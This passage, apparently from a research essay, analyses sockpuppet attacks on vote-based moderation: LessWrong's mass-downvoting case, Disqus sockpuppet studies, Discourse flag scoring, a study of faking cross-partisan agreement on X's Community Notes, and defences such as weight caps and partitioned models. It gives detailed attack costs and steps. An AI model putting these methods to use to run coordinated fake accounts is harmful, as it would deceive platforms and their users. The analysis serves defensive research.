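Thinkst also ran a controlled test on two mailing lists. The researchers sent one email with a link and left it alone, then sent another and had sockpuppets reply to it. The Register (2014) reported that the email with replies got hundreds more clicks within two days. In a second test, the sockpuppets started several other threads alongside the email, and clicks on its link fell. So someone who wants fewer people to read a message may not need to have it removed.

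Accounts at The New York Times were far easier to get than accounts on Reddit. Desai and colleagues registered at least 30,000 and put the total cost at 12 cents. Sharing 30,000 stories to manipulate a panel of popular articles cost another 18 cents. At that price, the thousand fake accounts in the influence limiter example would cost less than half a cent. The figure is old and comes from a site with very weak checks, so it is a poor guide to what accounts cost elsewhere. It does suggest that a forum should look at its own sign-up page before deciding how many fake accounts it needs to withstand.

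### One heavy downvoter on LessWrong

The LessWrong case began when a user complained that somebody was downvoting their comments in retaliation. A developer at Trike, the company that maintained the site, looked up the votes and found that one account had downvoted more than half of the user's comments, hundreds in all. The next heaviest downvoter had downvoted 15. In June 2014 Kaj_Sotala, a volunteer moderator whose only instructions had been to fight spam, posted *Policy for dealing with users suspected/guilty of mass-downvote harassment* to ask the site's members how to handle the case.

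The developer listed several possible responses:

- ask the downvoter for an explanation
- cancel each downvote with an upvote from an administrator's account
- give the victim back the lost karma, the site's running total of votes on a person's contributions
- take karma away from the downvoter
- ban the downvoter

Returning the karma would have been simple, but it would have left the victim's individual comments sorted as if the downvotes were genuine.

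Kaj_Sotala asked for the same report on other people who had complained. The same account was by far the heaviest downvoter of six more of them. In one case it had cast 26 times as many downvotes as the runner-up. When asked, its owner said he was weeding out people who weren't rational enough. The moderator banned him in July 2014, but the ban only stopped him from posting. He could still vote for another three weeks, until the developers changed the software.

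Another report was less clear. The complainant's heaviest downvoters had cast 150, 74, 55 and 36 downvotes against them, and several others had cast fewer. The pattern could have come from one or two people with a grudge or from many readers who disliked the comments. The moderator didn't think the numbers justified reversing anyone's votes. Such votes would be just as ambiguous in a model's training data, and there would be no way to get an explanation.

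LessWrong already limited each user's downvotes to four times their karma. A commenter in the 2014 discussion thought this would make it hard to run many sockpuppets, because each account would have to contribute something worthwhile. Another pointed out that sockpuppets can upvote each other. If someone runs five, each post by one gets four points from the others, which allow it 16 more downvotes.

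The moderators believed that the banned user kept coming back under new names. One later account had cast more than 800 downvotes on just three people. On 1 December 2016 the administrators stopped trying to keep up with these accounts and disabled downvoting for everyone. Vaniver (2016), in *Downvotes temporarily disabled*, announced that it would stay off until administrators could see who voted on comments, which would help them find the sockpuppets.

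A reader asked why LessWrong didn't raise the karma requirement for downvoting from 10 to 100. The reply in *Downvotes temporarily disabled* was that the moderators didn't yet know which accounts the attacker controlled, and that even with a requirement of 1,000 he might have twenty accounts that could still downvote. A very high requirement would also have skewed the votes, with perhaps 50 people able to vote down and 5,000 able to vote up.

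Somebody else had suggested allowing downvotes only from accounts with at least one well-received post. The objection was that an attacker would need to write at most one half-decent post per sockpuppet. In 2016 that took some work, and one member thought it would be a serious inconvenience if moderators caught each account within the hour. Language models can now write a half-decent post in seconds, so meeting this kind of requirement takes an attacker much less work.

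Undoing the downvotes would have repaired the damage, because none of this was data poisoning. But under virtual moderation, the accounts would still have the weights they had gained from planted comments.

The report that exposed the first account would also be a poor way to find Dai's attacker. It ranks the people who have downvoted a given member, but Dai's sockpuppets might vote on a victim's comments only once, and some of those votes could be upvotes. The sockpuppets would stand out in a report on whoever posted the planted comments. But that report is only made if someone asks for it, and the owner of a spam account has no reason to complain.

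### Sockpuppets under news articles

Disqus provides the comment sections of many news sites, and Desai and colleagues used its public data to look for sockpuppets run by other people. For each comment on stories about a controversial topic, they collected the registered users who had voted and measured how much their registration dates varied. The dates are scattered over years on an ordinary comment, but on some comments the voters had all registered within minutes of each other.

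Those accounts also had usernames that combined a first name and a surname, with matching email addresses. The researchers searched about 5,000 accounts with neighbouring ID numbers for the same signs. The suspicious ones had registered at regular intervals, in alphabetical order.

The search confirmed 186 sockpuppets. Over four months they posted 7,269 comments, mainly on the sites of CNN, Al Jazeera and The Jerusalem Post, and 1,487 of the comments were duplicates. They also upvoted each other's comments. Desai and colleagues didn't know who was behind them. Part of the search relied on a flaw that exposed users' email addresses. The researchers reported the flaw and Disqus fixed it, so an outsider couldn't repeat the whole search today.

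These accounts were trying to get their own comments read. Most of the sockpuppets in *An Army of Me* seem to have had the same aim. The study used a complete record, supplied by Disqus, of nine communities with 2.9 million users. It counted two accounts as sockpuppets if, in at least three discussions, they had posted from the same internet address within 15 minutes of each other. It found 3,656 sockpuppets, or about one account in 800. They formed 1,623 groups, most with only two members.

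The study then compared them with ordinary users who had posted about as often and in the same discussions:

| | Sockpuppets | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on each other's posts, per pair of accounts | 9.35 | 0.40 |
| Share of votes received that were downvotes | 51% | 43% |
| Posts that readers reported | 5% | 2.6% |
| Posts that moderators deleted | 11% | 8% |

The clearest difference is that sockpuppets vote for each other. When one sockpuppet in a pair voted on the other's post, the vote was positive 98.7% of the time. The less active account in a pair also voted for the main account about three times as often as the main account voted for it.

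The deletion figures are some evidence that planted comments were rare. An account that posted only comments a moderator was sure to hide would have a deletion rate near 100%, but the sockpuppets' average was 11%. That average could still include a few such accounts, and the study was not designed to find them.

The study also had to find sockpuppets through their comments. It would have missed accounts that voted but never commented, and operators who used a separate address for each account. To avoid mistaking people who shared a connection for one person, it left out the 5% of accounts that had posted from the most addresses. That was a sensible precaution, but it probably removed some of the most deceptive accounts.

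Finding one sockpuppet made it much easier to find its partner. The study trained a classifier to tell sockpuppets from matched ordinary users and scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random sockpuppet above a random ordinary user. Guessing gives 0.5. The classifier reached 0.68 on single accounts, which is a weak basis for a ban, and 0.91 when one sockpuppet was already known and the task was to find the other. The most useful clues were in the accounts' activity, such as how often they took part in the same discussions.

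This result is fairly encouraging for a forum worried about vote patterns, because accounts that must all vote on the same planted comments leave the kind of shared activity that reveals pairs. But the data predate language models that can write convincing comments for each account separately, which makes it easy to remove the similarities in writing style that were some of the study's clues.

### Reports that count for more when they were right before

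Readers can also remove a comment by reporting it. Desai and colleagues found that four or five spam reports were enough to remove a comment on one comment system used at Fox News. With a fixed threshold like that, anyone with five accounts can remove any comment they choose.

Discourse weighs the reports instead. It calls them flags, and Discourse's *Managing user reputation and flag priorities* describes how the software records whether staff agreed with, disagreed with or ignored each person's flags. It uses the last 100 of them to work out an accuracy bonus. In the terms of virtual moderation, the staff's verdict is the label, the flag is the feature and the flag's score is the weight. Discourse uses a fixed formula, however, where Christiano proposed a trained model. Before any extra points for the type of flag, the score is

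flag score = 1 + trust level + accuracy bonus

The trust level is a rank that starts at 0 for newcomers and rises to 4. Discourse adds up the scores of everyone who flagged a post and hides the post when the total passes a threshold, which administrators can change. Likes make no difference, so the five honest upvotes that gave the target some protection under naive Bayes would give it none here.

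As an example, one version of the guide to flags from Discourse says that three users at level 1 or two at level 2 are enough to hide a post. If nobody has a bonus, both come to six points. Taking six as the threshold, the formula gives the following:

| Trust level | Score with no bonus | Flags needed with no bonus | Bonus at which one flag is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
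| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The guides don't give the size of the bonus, so they don't show how many correct flags it takes to move from the third column to the fourth. But the developers explained that accurate users gain more credibility as they continue to flag, and that anyone who is wrong more than 30% of the time loses some.

This second rule corrected an earlier version that gave everybody a positive bonus, even people whose flags were usually wrong. Forum owners had complained that a single flag could hide a post. After the change, one owner complained that it was impossible to explain to users how many flags a post needed, and asked whether a single flag could still hide one. The developers answered that in most cases it no longer would. The owner would have preferred a simple minimum number of flaggers, which would be easier to understand but also easier for an attacker with enough accounts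 to exploit.

We can use the 30% rule to work out how long sockpuppets could keep going. Suppose three level 1 accounts each flag the 40 planted comments from the earlier example, and the staff agree every time. Each account can then falsely flag the same 17 posts and still be right 70% of the time (40 out of 57). Their bonus isn't negative up to that point, so their three flags together always reach six points, and all 17 posts disappear. In the long run they need seven planted comments for every three false flags, which is somewhat worse for the attacker than the three planted comments for every two wrongful hides under the influence limiter.

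Each of the three accounts also gets full credit for the same 40 comments. Discourse scores each account separately and adds the scores, much as naive Bayes does, so a copy of an account counts as much as the original.

Discourse is in one respect harder to fool than a model that learns from votes, because a flag can only count towards hiding a post. Sockpuppets can't disguise their signal as an upvote or encode it in a pattern of upvotes and downvotes. Anyone who looks at the flags on a targeted post will see that three accounts wanted it hidden.

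For a single target, though, the attacker doesn't need any training. Three level 1 accounts with no record add up to six points. Planting comments is only worthwhile for someone who wants to hide many posts or use fewer accounts. The simpler attack works, which may be another reason why the full attack is hard to find in practice.

Newcomers are the easiest targets. According to Discourse's current guide, one spam flag from a user at level 3 or above hides a level 0 user's post by default. If at least three people flag a newcomer's posts as spam and the flags' total score is high enough, the software stops the newcomer from posting until a moderator reviews the flags. Flags from five people can close a whole discussion for four hours if their total score is high enough. *Posts are hidden after a single flag*, a thread on Discourse's support forum, explains that spam, off-topic and inappropriate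 flags can hide a post automatically but "something else" flags can't.

Discourse protects people from false flags mainly through staff review. A flagged post goes into a queue where staff can see who flagged it. The earlier calculations lacked this review, and the damage was large because the moderator never checked hidden comments and so never corrected the model. Anyone working through the queue would easily notice seventeen false flags from the same three accounts. If nobody does this work, the software deletes hidden posts after 30 days by default.

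The author can also restore the post without waiting for the staff. Discourse sends a private message explaining how, and the post reappears as soon as the author edits it. The sockpuppets can flag it again, but then a moderator has to decide.

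## How coordinated raters can fake agreement on Community Notes

Community Notes is the crowdsourced fact-checking system on X. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate each note "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful". With no moderator to settle disputes, an algorithm determines from those ratings whether ordinary users see the note. The algorithm looks for support from people who usually disagree with each other, so a large crowd of like-minded raters isn't supposed to be enough.

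In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) tested whether a few coordinated accounts could fake that kind of support. Of the attacks that have been measured, theirs is the most similar to Dai's. The accounts first rate many notes according to a plan, and the algorithm learns from those ratings how to interpret their later ones.

### Why one-sided support counts for little

The algorithm uses matrix factorization, a method from film recommendation that learns a few numbers for each user and each item from a sparse table of ratings. It codes Helpful as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0, and models each rating as

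predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the global mean, or how favourable ratings are overall.
- iᵤ is the rater's intercept, or how generous this rater is.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the rater's and the note's factors, their positions on a single scale of viewpoints. The algorithm finds this scale by itself, and it usually corresponds to political orientation.
- iₙ is the note's intercept, the support that the other terms don't explain.

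X shows a note if its intercept is above a threshold, typically 0.40. According to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the note's factor must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

If the raters' numbers stay fixed, scoring a note amounts to fitting a straight line. Each rater is a point on a graph, with their factor on the horizontal axis and their rating minus μ and iᵤ on the vertical axis. The line's slope is the note's factor, and its height at zero is the note's intercept, which is roughly the support to expect from a rater in the middle.

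When all of a note's support comes from one side, a flat line with a large intercept and a steep line with a large factor can fit the ratings about equally well. A flat line would mean that raters supported the note for its quality, and a steep line that they supported it because of a shared viewpoint. Training penalises large intercepts five times as heavily as large factors (0.15 against 0.03, according to Truong and colleagues), so it selects the steep line.

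The table shows this calculation for invented notes. The calculation sets μ and every rater's intercept to 0.17, as Selvam and colleagues do, and scales the penalties by the average number of ratings per note, about 69.

| Ratings on the note | Note's intercept | Shown at 0.40? |
|---|---|---|
| 40 Helpful, all from raters at −0.5 | 0.26 | no |
| 80 Helpful, all from raters at −0.5 | 0.28 | no |
| 40 Helpful from −0.5 and 4 Helpful from +0.4 | 0.41 | yes |
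| 20 Helpful from −0.5 and 20 Helpful from +0.5 | 0.52 | yes |

Forty more supporters from the same side add almost nothing, but four from the other side are enough to get the note shown. This defends well against a crowd that all votes the same way, including the identical sockpuppets that took over the 2011 algorithm. However, an attacker could get the note shown by creating four accounts that appear to be from the other side.

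### Accounts that disagree first and agree later

The attacker's accounts first rate existing notes so that the algorithm places the accounts at different points on the scale. They then all rate the target note Helpful, and the algorithm treats this as agreement between people with different views.

To place an account, the attacker picks a position, uses the formula to predict how someone there would rate a note, and gives the closest of the three ratings. For example, if a note has an intercept of 0.1 and a factor of −0.8, the formula predicts 0.76 for an account at −0.4 and 0.12 for an account at +0.4, so the first account rates the note Helpful and the second rates it Not Helpful. After enough of these ratings, the two accounts look like political opponents.

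To do this, the attacker needs each note's intercept and factor. X publishes its code and all the ratings, but the ratings come out 48 hours late, so the attacker has to predict both values for new notes. Selvam and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict them from a note's text alone, without the post it was attached to or the pages it linked to. They trained it on notes written up to September 2024 and tested it on about 115,000 notes from November 2024 to January 2025. Its predictions were only moderately accurate, but they were accurate enough for the attack.

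The researchers then simulated 100 attacking accounts on X's public data, which contained 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. They assigned the accounts target positions spaced evenly from −0.5 to 0.5 and had each one rate 100 randomly chosen notes. When they reran the matrix factorization with these ratings included, the accounts were spread across both sides, from about −0.4 to 0.4, but didn't reach the extremes.

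This attack gives each account a position on a scale. Unlike Dai's attack, it doesn't use a moderator's labels or associate a particular combination of votes with an outcome. The attacker also doesn't have to plant anything, because the accounts can practise on the many existing notes. In both attacks, the attacker controls an account's history, which determines what its next vote will do.

### How many notes ten ratings can move

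Selvam and colleagues next estimated how many extra ratings it would take to raise each note's intercept above 0.40. They added one rating at a time, always the one that raised the intercept most, and recalculated the note's numbers after each. They used only notes less than two weeks old, because X locks a note's status after that.

The table gives the share of notes that fewer than ten added ratings could push over the threshold. Each row includes the notes in the rows above it.

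| Intercept before the attack | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper reports that attackers could manipulate up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes this way, assuming their accounts can fall anywhere between −1 and 1. Real contributors do span that range, but the simulated accounts only reached about 0.4 in either direction, so 7.0% is the better estimate for the simulated attack.

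"Lower-quality" here means that a note scored below the median. Such a note may still be accurate, since a note can score badly if it has only reached people on one side. The result therefore measures how easily attackers can change a score, and gives little indication of how many false notes they could get onto X.

An attacker would need only approximate control over the accounts' positions. When Selvam and colleagues moved each account to a random point within 0.15 of the best one, the attack needed at most one extra rating in 99% of cases.

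A more careful attacker might need fewer ratings than estimated. The estimate came from adding the best single rating each time, which doesn't always find the best combination, and from treating every attacking account as average in generosity. An account with a history of harsh ratings would have more influence when it rated something Helpful. If its intercept were −0.1 instead of 0.17, its Helpful rating would enter the line fit as 0.93 instead of 0.66.

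The calculation assumes that nobody else rates the note during the attack. On X, a note that gains Helpful status becomes more visible and attracts new ratings, which can make a poor note lose the status. The attacker would then have to keep adding ratings to maintain the status.

### When "Not Helpful" raises the score

Oddly, a Not Helpful rating can raise a note's score, as an appendix to the paper shows. Suppose the existing supporters are all clustered near −0.5, and an account at −1 rates the note Not Helpful. On the graph, this puts a low point to the left of a high cluster. The fitted line now climbs steeply from the low point to the cluster, so it crosses the middle of the scale higher than before.

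With the forty supporters from the first table, all on one side, this Not Helpful rating raises the note's intercept from 0.26 to 0.31. A Helpful rating from the same account would raise it only to 0.27. Five such Not Helpful ratings would bring the intercept to 0.42, above the threshold, without anyone on the other side having seen the note.

The effect requires an account whose factor is further out than the supporters' factors, which must be close together. In the appendix example, their variance must be below about 0.25. Selvam and colleagues expected this to be the best move only in rare cases, and the factors of their simulated accounts never reached −1. They still considered the effect undesirable.

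Under virtual moderation, a forum could prevent a similar reversal by not counting upvotes towards hiding a comment. In Community Notes, the reversal comes from the geometry of the line, so it can happen even if the account has no history of reversed ratings.

### Pushing a shown note out of view

Dai's attacker wants to remove something, and the nearest equivalent on X is making a note lose its Helpful status. Selvam and colleagues looked for the ratings that lower a note's intercept most, and found that a handful of ratings could push the intercepts of many shown notes below 0.40.

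Suppose 20 contributors at −0.5 and 20 at +0.5 rate a note, and 17 on each side find it Helpful. Its intercept is 0.405, barely enough for Helpful status. One Not Helpful rating from the middle of the scale lowers it to 0.391, and a second lowers it to 0.377. The attacker would need the second rating if X let the note keep its status until its intercept fell below 0.39, as it sometimes does.

If all forty had rated the note Helpful, its intercept would be 0.52, and the attacker would need nine Not Helpful ratings from accounts in the middle, or ten if they all came from accounts at −0.4. Faking agreement therefore takes accounts on both sides, but an attacker can break it from one side with hardly any more ratings than it would take from the middle. An attacker who only wants to remove notes can skip most of the first phase.

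X also lets raters tag a low rating with a reason, such as "Sources not included or unreliable", and these tags could make removal easier. If a note collects many of them, the intercept it needs rises from 0.40 to 0.50, which would leave even the unanimously supported note with almost no margin.

People have already coordinated to try to remove notes. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes a Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra, with more than 160,000 subscribers and a matching account on X. In March 2025 the account claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. A note correcting the claim gained Helpful status about three hours after someone proposed it. The channel then asked its subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and the note lost that status about a day later. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, found at least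 twenty other such requests from this channel and another.

The timing is suggestive, but notes can also lose their status through ordinary disagreement, and CJR doesn't report how many subscribers did as the channel asked. The publication Indicator found a more sustained effort during the 2024 UK election. A group of X users worked together to remove notes from Conservative Party accounts, and an unusually large share of notes disappeared from 84 tweets by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and others connected to the party. Indicator couldn't tell who was behind it. Neither case required training the algorithm, since ordinary partisans already have rating histories.

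Truong and colleagues simulated this kind of suppression on a larger scale. They ran X's open-source algorithm on synthetic ratings, adjusted to match the real mix of ratings and numbers of ratings per note and per rater. Each dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings. Some raters were "bad raters". They rated honestly, which works like casting camouflage votes, until they came across a note that deserved to be shown, and then swapped their Helpful and Not Helpful ratings.

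When the bad raters attacked every good note and made up about 12% of all raters, no good notes appeared, and every note that did appear was unhelpful. When they attacked only notes on one side of the scale, they needed to be about 20% of raters to suppress all the good notes on that side. The share of that side's notes that the algorithm published fell from around 20% to around 1%, while the other side's notes were almost unaffected. If honest raters were polarized, or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% bad raters could be enough.

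Per note, these percentages are fairly close to Selvam and colleagues' handful of accounts. The average note in Truong's simulation had 92 ratings, so 5% comes to about five bad ratings per note and 20% to about 18. The attack sounds much harder as a share of all raters, since 5% of the 1.15 million raters in X's June 2025 data would be about 58,000 people. But Truong's bad raters were trying to suppress thousands of notes and couldn't choose which ones they rated.

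To filter out bad raters, X discards a person's ratings if fewer than two thirds of them match the statuses that the algorithm gives the notes, much like Discourse's 30% limit on wrong flags. The filter worked well while bad raters were rare. When their share rose above about 12%, they changed the statuses themselves, so their ratings counted as correct. A forum with a moderator is better protected because it checks sockpuppets against the moderator's decisions, which they can't change.

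Truong and colleagues' bad raters could also recognise a good note perfectly, which real attackers can't. Even without an attack, the algorithm failed to publish 30–40% of good notes in the mildest conditions and more than 80% when raters differed greatly in generosity. In a test where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, it failed to publish only 1.3%. Sparse ratings therefore seem to be much of the problem, as they were for the 2011 algorithm.

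### What the attack costs

Selvam and colleagues estimated the cost of moving a single note as

cost = model training + ratings × accounts per rating × cost per account + ratings × cost per rating

The estimated cost of training the model is about zero, because a free trial of a commercial text-processing service covers all the notes. X requires a verified phone number from a trusted carrier, and the cheapest prepaid plan in the US costs $3 a month. A rating takes about ten seconds, which is worth about five cents at California's minimum wage. Ten accounts that each cast one rating would therefore cost $30 for phone plans and $0.50 for labor, or $30.50 in total.

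This estimate covers the second phase but not the 100 practice ratings each account casts in the first. Paying someone five cents per rating to cast all 1,000 by hand would add $50, though a script would cost less. Accounts must also be at least six months old before they can rate. If the attacker has to pay for the phone numbers for all six months, the phone bill rises from $30 to $180 and the total to about $230.

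But the attacker can reuse the accounts. Spread over 20 notes, $230 comes to $11.50 per note, plus 50 cents for the ratings. Either way, almost anyone with a political or commercial reason to try the attack could afford it. The phone check still makes these accounts far more expensive than the ones Desai and colleagues registered at The New York Times.

The cost model is mainly useful for comparing defences. Making accounts harder to get would raise the largest cost but exclude some honest contributors. Raising the threshold or requiring more ratings would delay good notes. The remaining term is the number of accounts the attacker needs for each rating that counts, which is one as long as people can choose which notes they rate.

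### Safeguards around the core algorithm

X has several other checks, and the figures above leave them out.

**Correlated-rater detection** looks for accounts whose ratings match suspiciously well. X can discard those ratings, or score the note again without them and see how much the intercept changes. In May 2025, X extended the method to coordination between note writers and raters, according to BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025). X said suspicious ratings no longer help a note gain Helpful status. Social Media Today interpreted this to mean that X treats coordinated ratings as if one user had cast them all.

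This check should work better against Dai's attack than against the one on X. Dai's sockpuppets all vote on the same planted comments, so their overlap is obvious before they vote on the target. The simulated accounts on X each rated a random 100 notes out of 1.85 million, so two of them would almost never have rated the same note before. Their ratings overlap only on the targets, and the pattern becomes clearer each time the attacker reuses the same group. A forum attacker could avoid the early overlap by planting separate comments for each sockpuppet, but that takes several times as many comments.

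**A limit on very active raters** holds a note back if its score is too low when recalculated without the most active 0.1% of raters. This does little against a new group of attackers. The average rater in Truong and colleagues' data had cast about 115 ratings, so an account with 100 practice ratings looks ordinary. Accounts that take part in many attacks could eventually be excluded.

**A minimum from each side** requires a note to have at least four Helpful ratings from raters with positive factors and four from raters with negative ones. This would keep the five Not Helpful ratings in the earlier example from working, because that note has no supporters on the positive side. It hardly affects the main attack, which already creates accounts on both sides. The four accounts at +0.4 in the first table supply exactly the four positive-side ratings required.

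X has deployed **population sample filtering**, the new defence that came out of the paper. Many people rate notes they happen to see or have looked for. Others rate notes because X asked them to, through a notification or a feed of notes that need ratings. X now calculates a second score from the requested ratings alone. If the two scores differ by too much, X doesn't show the note.

Random sampling targets the last term in the cost model. If X asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, there would be about a 90% chance that it asked none of the attacker's ten accounts. To expect ten of them in the sample, the attacker would need 1,000 accounts, which would raise the cost from about $30 to about $3,000. Honest contributors could still rate whatever they liked, and nobody would need to prove their identity.

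Asking members at random would also weaken both stages of Dai's attack. If a forum asked each member about 1% of comments and counted only those votes, each sockpuppet would vote, on average, on fewer than one of 40 planted comments. The chance of all three sockpuppets being asked about the target would be one in a million. But a forum with 100 members would then get only about one vote per comment, so it would have to ask far more often, and members might get tired of answering.

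X's version is less strict than that. It includes ratings from a feed of notes, and Selvam and colleagues didn't measure how often an attacker could find a target there. They also describe it as a check on notes that are about to be shown, and describe no equivalent for shown notes that coordinated raters are pushing down. A forum worried about wrongful hiding would need that second kind of check. If a comment would be hidden based on the freely chosen votes but not on the requested ones, the forum should leave it up until a moderator has read it.

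Selvam and colleagues tested only the core algorithm, and only in simulation. Their figures are therefore probably too pessimistic for X as it now operates, but nobody outside the company can say by how much. They also didn't report how many attacks the new filter stops, and the hundredfold increase comes from the cost model.

Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and the first author was an intern there. They know the production system well, but they have a reason to present it as repairable. The code and ratings are public, so other researchers can at least check the attack. Truong and colleagues, who had no such connection to xAI, also found the core algorithm easy to manipulate.

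Changes that have drawn attention since July 2026 mostly concern other parts of the system. That month Elon Musk announced that X would send a direct message to people who had interacted with a post that later received a note, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026). This would give each note more readers, so attackers would gain more from faking or removing notes.

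AI systems now write some of the notes, but people still rate them. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, by an election researcher, describes a bot that drafts corrections to election rumours. Accurate, neutral wording did not guarantee that raters would approve a draft. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found in October 2026 that 93.1% of the false claims it checked about the US midterm elections had no note. Slow or divided raters would have the same effect as manipulation, so this figure isn't evidence of manipulation.

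Meta has also built a notes system on X's code, and in September 2026 it said it had begun tests in 16 Latin American countries. Its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, had already warned that AI would make it easier to run large numbers of coordinated accounts, according to The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match*. Truong and colleagues noted that Meta gives outsiders no access to its data or its version of the algorithm. This makes an attack harder to plan, since the attacker can't calculate where the algorithm places the accounts, but it also prevents independent researchers from repeating the attack tests on Meta's system.

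## Defences compared on one worked example

The target is the good comment from the first attack example. It has five honest upvotes, each worth 4 to 1 in favour of showing it, and the prior odds of hiding are 1 to 3. Each trained sockpuppet's usual vote favours hiding by about 118 to 1. Suppose the forum uses naive Bayes and hides a comment once the predicted chance of a hide passes 50%. One sockpuppet raises that chance to 3.7% and two raise it to 82%, so the attacker needs two accounts.

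Naive Bayes makes this a hard test, but it also makes the effect of each defence by itself easier to see. A real forum should fit the weights jointly, as logistic regression does, whatever else it adds.

### Upvotes that can never hide a comment

The forum can prevent upvotes from counting as evidence for hiding a comment. If an account's upvotes mostly fall on comments the moderator hides, the model then treats those upvotes as no evidence (a ratio of 1). One upvoting and one downvoting sockpuppet then reach only 3.7%, because only the downvote counts. The up-down-up trio also drops from 99.8% to 3.7%.

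The attacker can respond by having every account downvote. Two downvoters still reach 82%, but the attack is now easier to notice because the target shows two downvotes, and a moderator who wonders why it disappeared can look up who cast them.

The restriction prevents the forum from learning from people like Ben, who upvoted what the moderator hid. If the forum retrains the three-voter model without negative weights, Ben's weight is zero, and the model gives the comment that he and Cleo upvoted a 50% chance of being hidden instead of 67%. That loss seems small unless the forum has many voters like Ben.

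Malware detection has a stricter version of this rule. Attackers add harmless-looking features to a malicious program until they outweigh the suspicious ones. A monotone detector's score can only rise when features are added, so adding harmless ones doesn't help. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that the leading attacks never evade such detectors, but that the detectors often do much worse on ordinary programs because harmless features can't lower the score.

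Restricting upvotes alone doesn't give a forum the same protection. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) describes how a detector can guarantee robustness either by using only features that attackers can hardly change, or by using a monotone classifier with features that attackers can only increase. Sockpuppets can cast either kind of vote, so a forum that wanted the second guarantee would have to ignore downvotes as well.

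*DSybil*, a recommender built by Yu, Shi and colleagues, counts only votes that call an item good. They proved that negative votes could never reduce the number of bad recommendations in their setting. But their users only want to find some good items, such as a few news stories to read, and don't mind missing the rest. A forum that ignored downvotes would have to keep every comment hidden until somebody upvoted it, or leave unrated spam up.

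### A ceiling on each account's vote

Suppose no account's vote can count for more than 4 to 1, however good its record. The prior odds and the five honest upvotes start the target at 1 to 3 × 4⁵, and each sockpuppet now multiplies the odds by 4:

odds of hiding = 4ᵏ / (3 × 4⁵)

Five sockpuppets cancel the five upvotes and return the target to the prior of 25%. A sixth raises it to 57%, so the attacker needs six accounts instead of two. If the forum hides comments only above 90%, the attacker needs eight instead of three.

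The attacker can open more accounts or vote before anyone else does. A single capped downvote moves a new comment with no honest votes from 25% to 57%. Logistic regression already splits the weight among sockpuppets that vote together, so in that model the cap matters mainly against a lone account. Without the cap, that account's downvote would move a comment with no other votes to about 94% instead of 57%.

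The same cap applies to reliable members. A careful reader whose downvote deserves 50 to 1 could otherwise bring an unrated advertisement to 94% alone, but with the cap it takes three such readers to get past 90%.

Researchers have tried weight limits on detectors for Android malware. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) found that limiting the largest weight spreads influence more evenly over the features, so an attacker has to change more of them. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) writes the method, called Sec-SVM, as an ordinary linear classifier with an added constraint:

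lower limit ≤ wₖ ≤ upper limit, for every feature k

A forum that uses logistic regression could get both defences from a single constraint by setting the limits at 0 and 1.39. The lower limit stops upvotes from counting towards hiding, and the upper limit is the 4-to-1 cap, because e^1.39 is about 4.

The cap is probably weaker on a forum than in malware detection. Changing many features may break a malicious program, as *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* points out, but opening a sixth account doesn't interfere with the attack.

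### Counting a voting bloc once

If the forum finds accounts that always vote together and counts the whole group as a single vote, the target stays at 3.7% however many accounts the attacker has.

That holds only while the forum can recognise the group. If three downvoting sockpuppets each upvote a different good comment as camouflage, their records no longer match. A rule that requires identical records then counts them separately, and the target is back at 99.8%. The forum can loosen the rule to group accounts that share most of their downvotes.

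An attacker can get round the looser rule by giving each account different comments to train on. The original 40 planted comments are enough for all three accounts. If the attacker divides them into groups of 13, 13 and 14, the sockpuppets have no votes in common before they reach the target. Their votes on the target are still worth about 40, 40 and 43 to 1, and together bring it to 96%.

Grouping can also hurt the honest voters it should protect. Suppose the five honest upvoters are friends who read the same threads, and the rule merges them too. Their five upvotes then count as one, and a single sockpuppet gets the target to 91%. Berti-Equille found the same kind of problem, where discounting similar voters backfires if the largest group is also the most accurate.

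Grouping only the votes that count towards hiding a comment would keep authors from losing comments just because their supporters tend to agree. Honest members who downvote the same spam would still lose influence, so some spam would stay up longer.

### Eleven models and a majority

The forum can limit how many models each account influences instead of looking for sockpuppets. It assigns every account at random to one of 11 models, trains each model only on the votes of its own accounts, and follows the majority prediction. If nine models predict "show" and two predict "hide", three sockpuppets can change at most three predictions, so the comment stays up by at least six to five.

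The method comes from Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks*, where ℓ₀ refers to counting how many inputs an attacker changes. They call it feature partition aggregation. One of their motivating cases is a network of sensors in which an attacker controls one sensor and can falsify its reading in every record, during training and afterwards. A sockpuppet has the same kind of control over one column of votes. Apart from an adjustment for ties, the number of columns an attacker can control without changing the result is

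r = ⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. For nine against two, that is 7/2 rounded down, or three.

All 11 models output "show" for the target comment in the worked example, a better result than nine to two, because at most five models contain one of its upvoters and the others use the prior of 25%. No five accounts can overturn this result, since the attacker needs sockpuppets in six different models. With random assignment, that takes about eight accounts on average. Splitting up the accounts also prevents any model from learning a combination of votes from accounts in different models.

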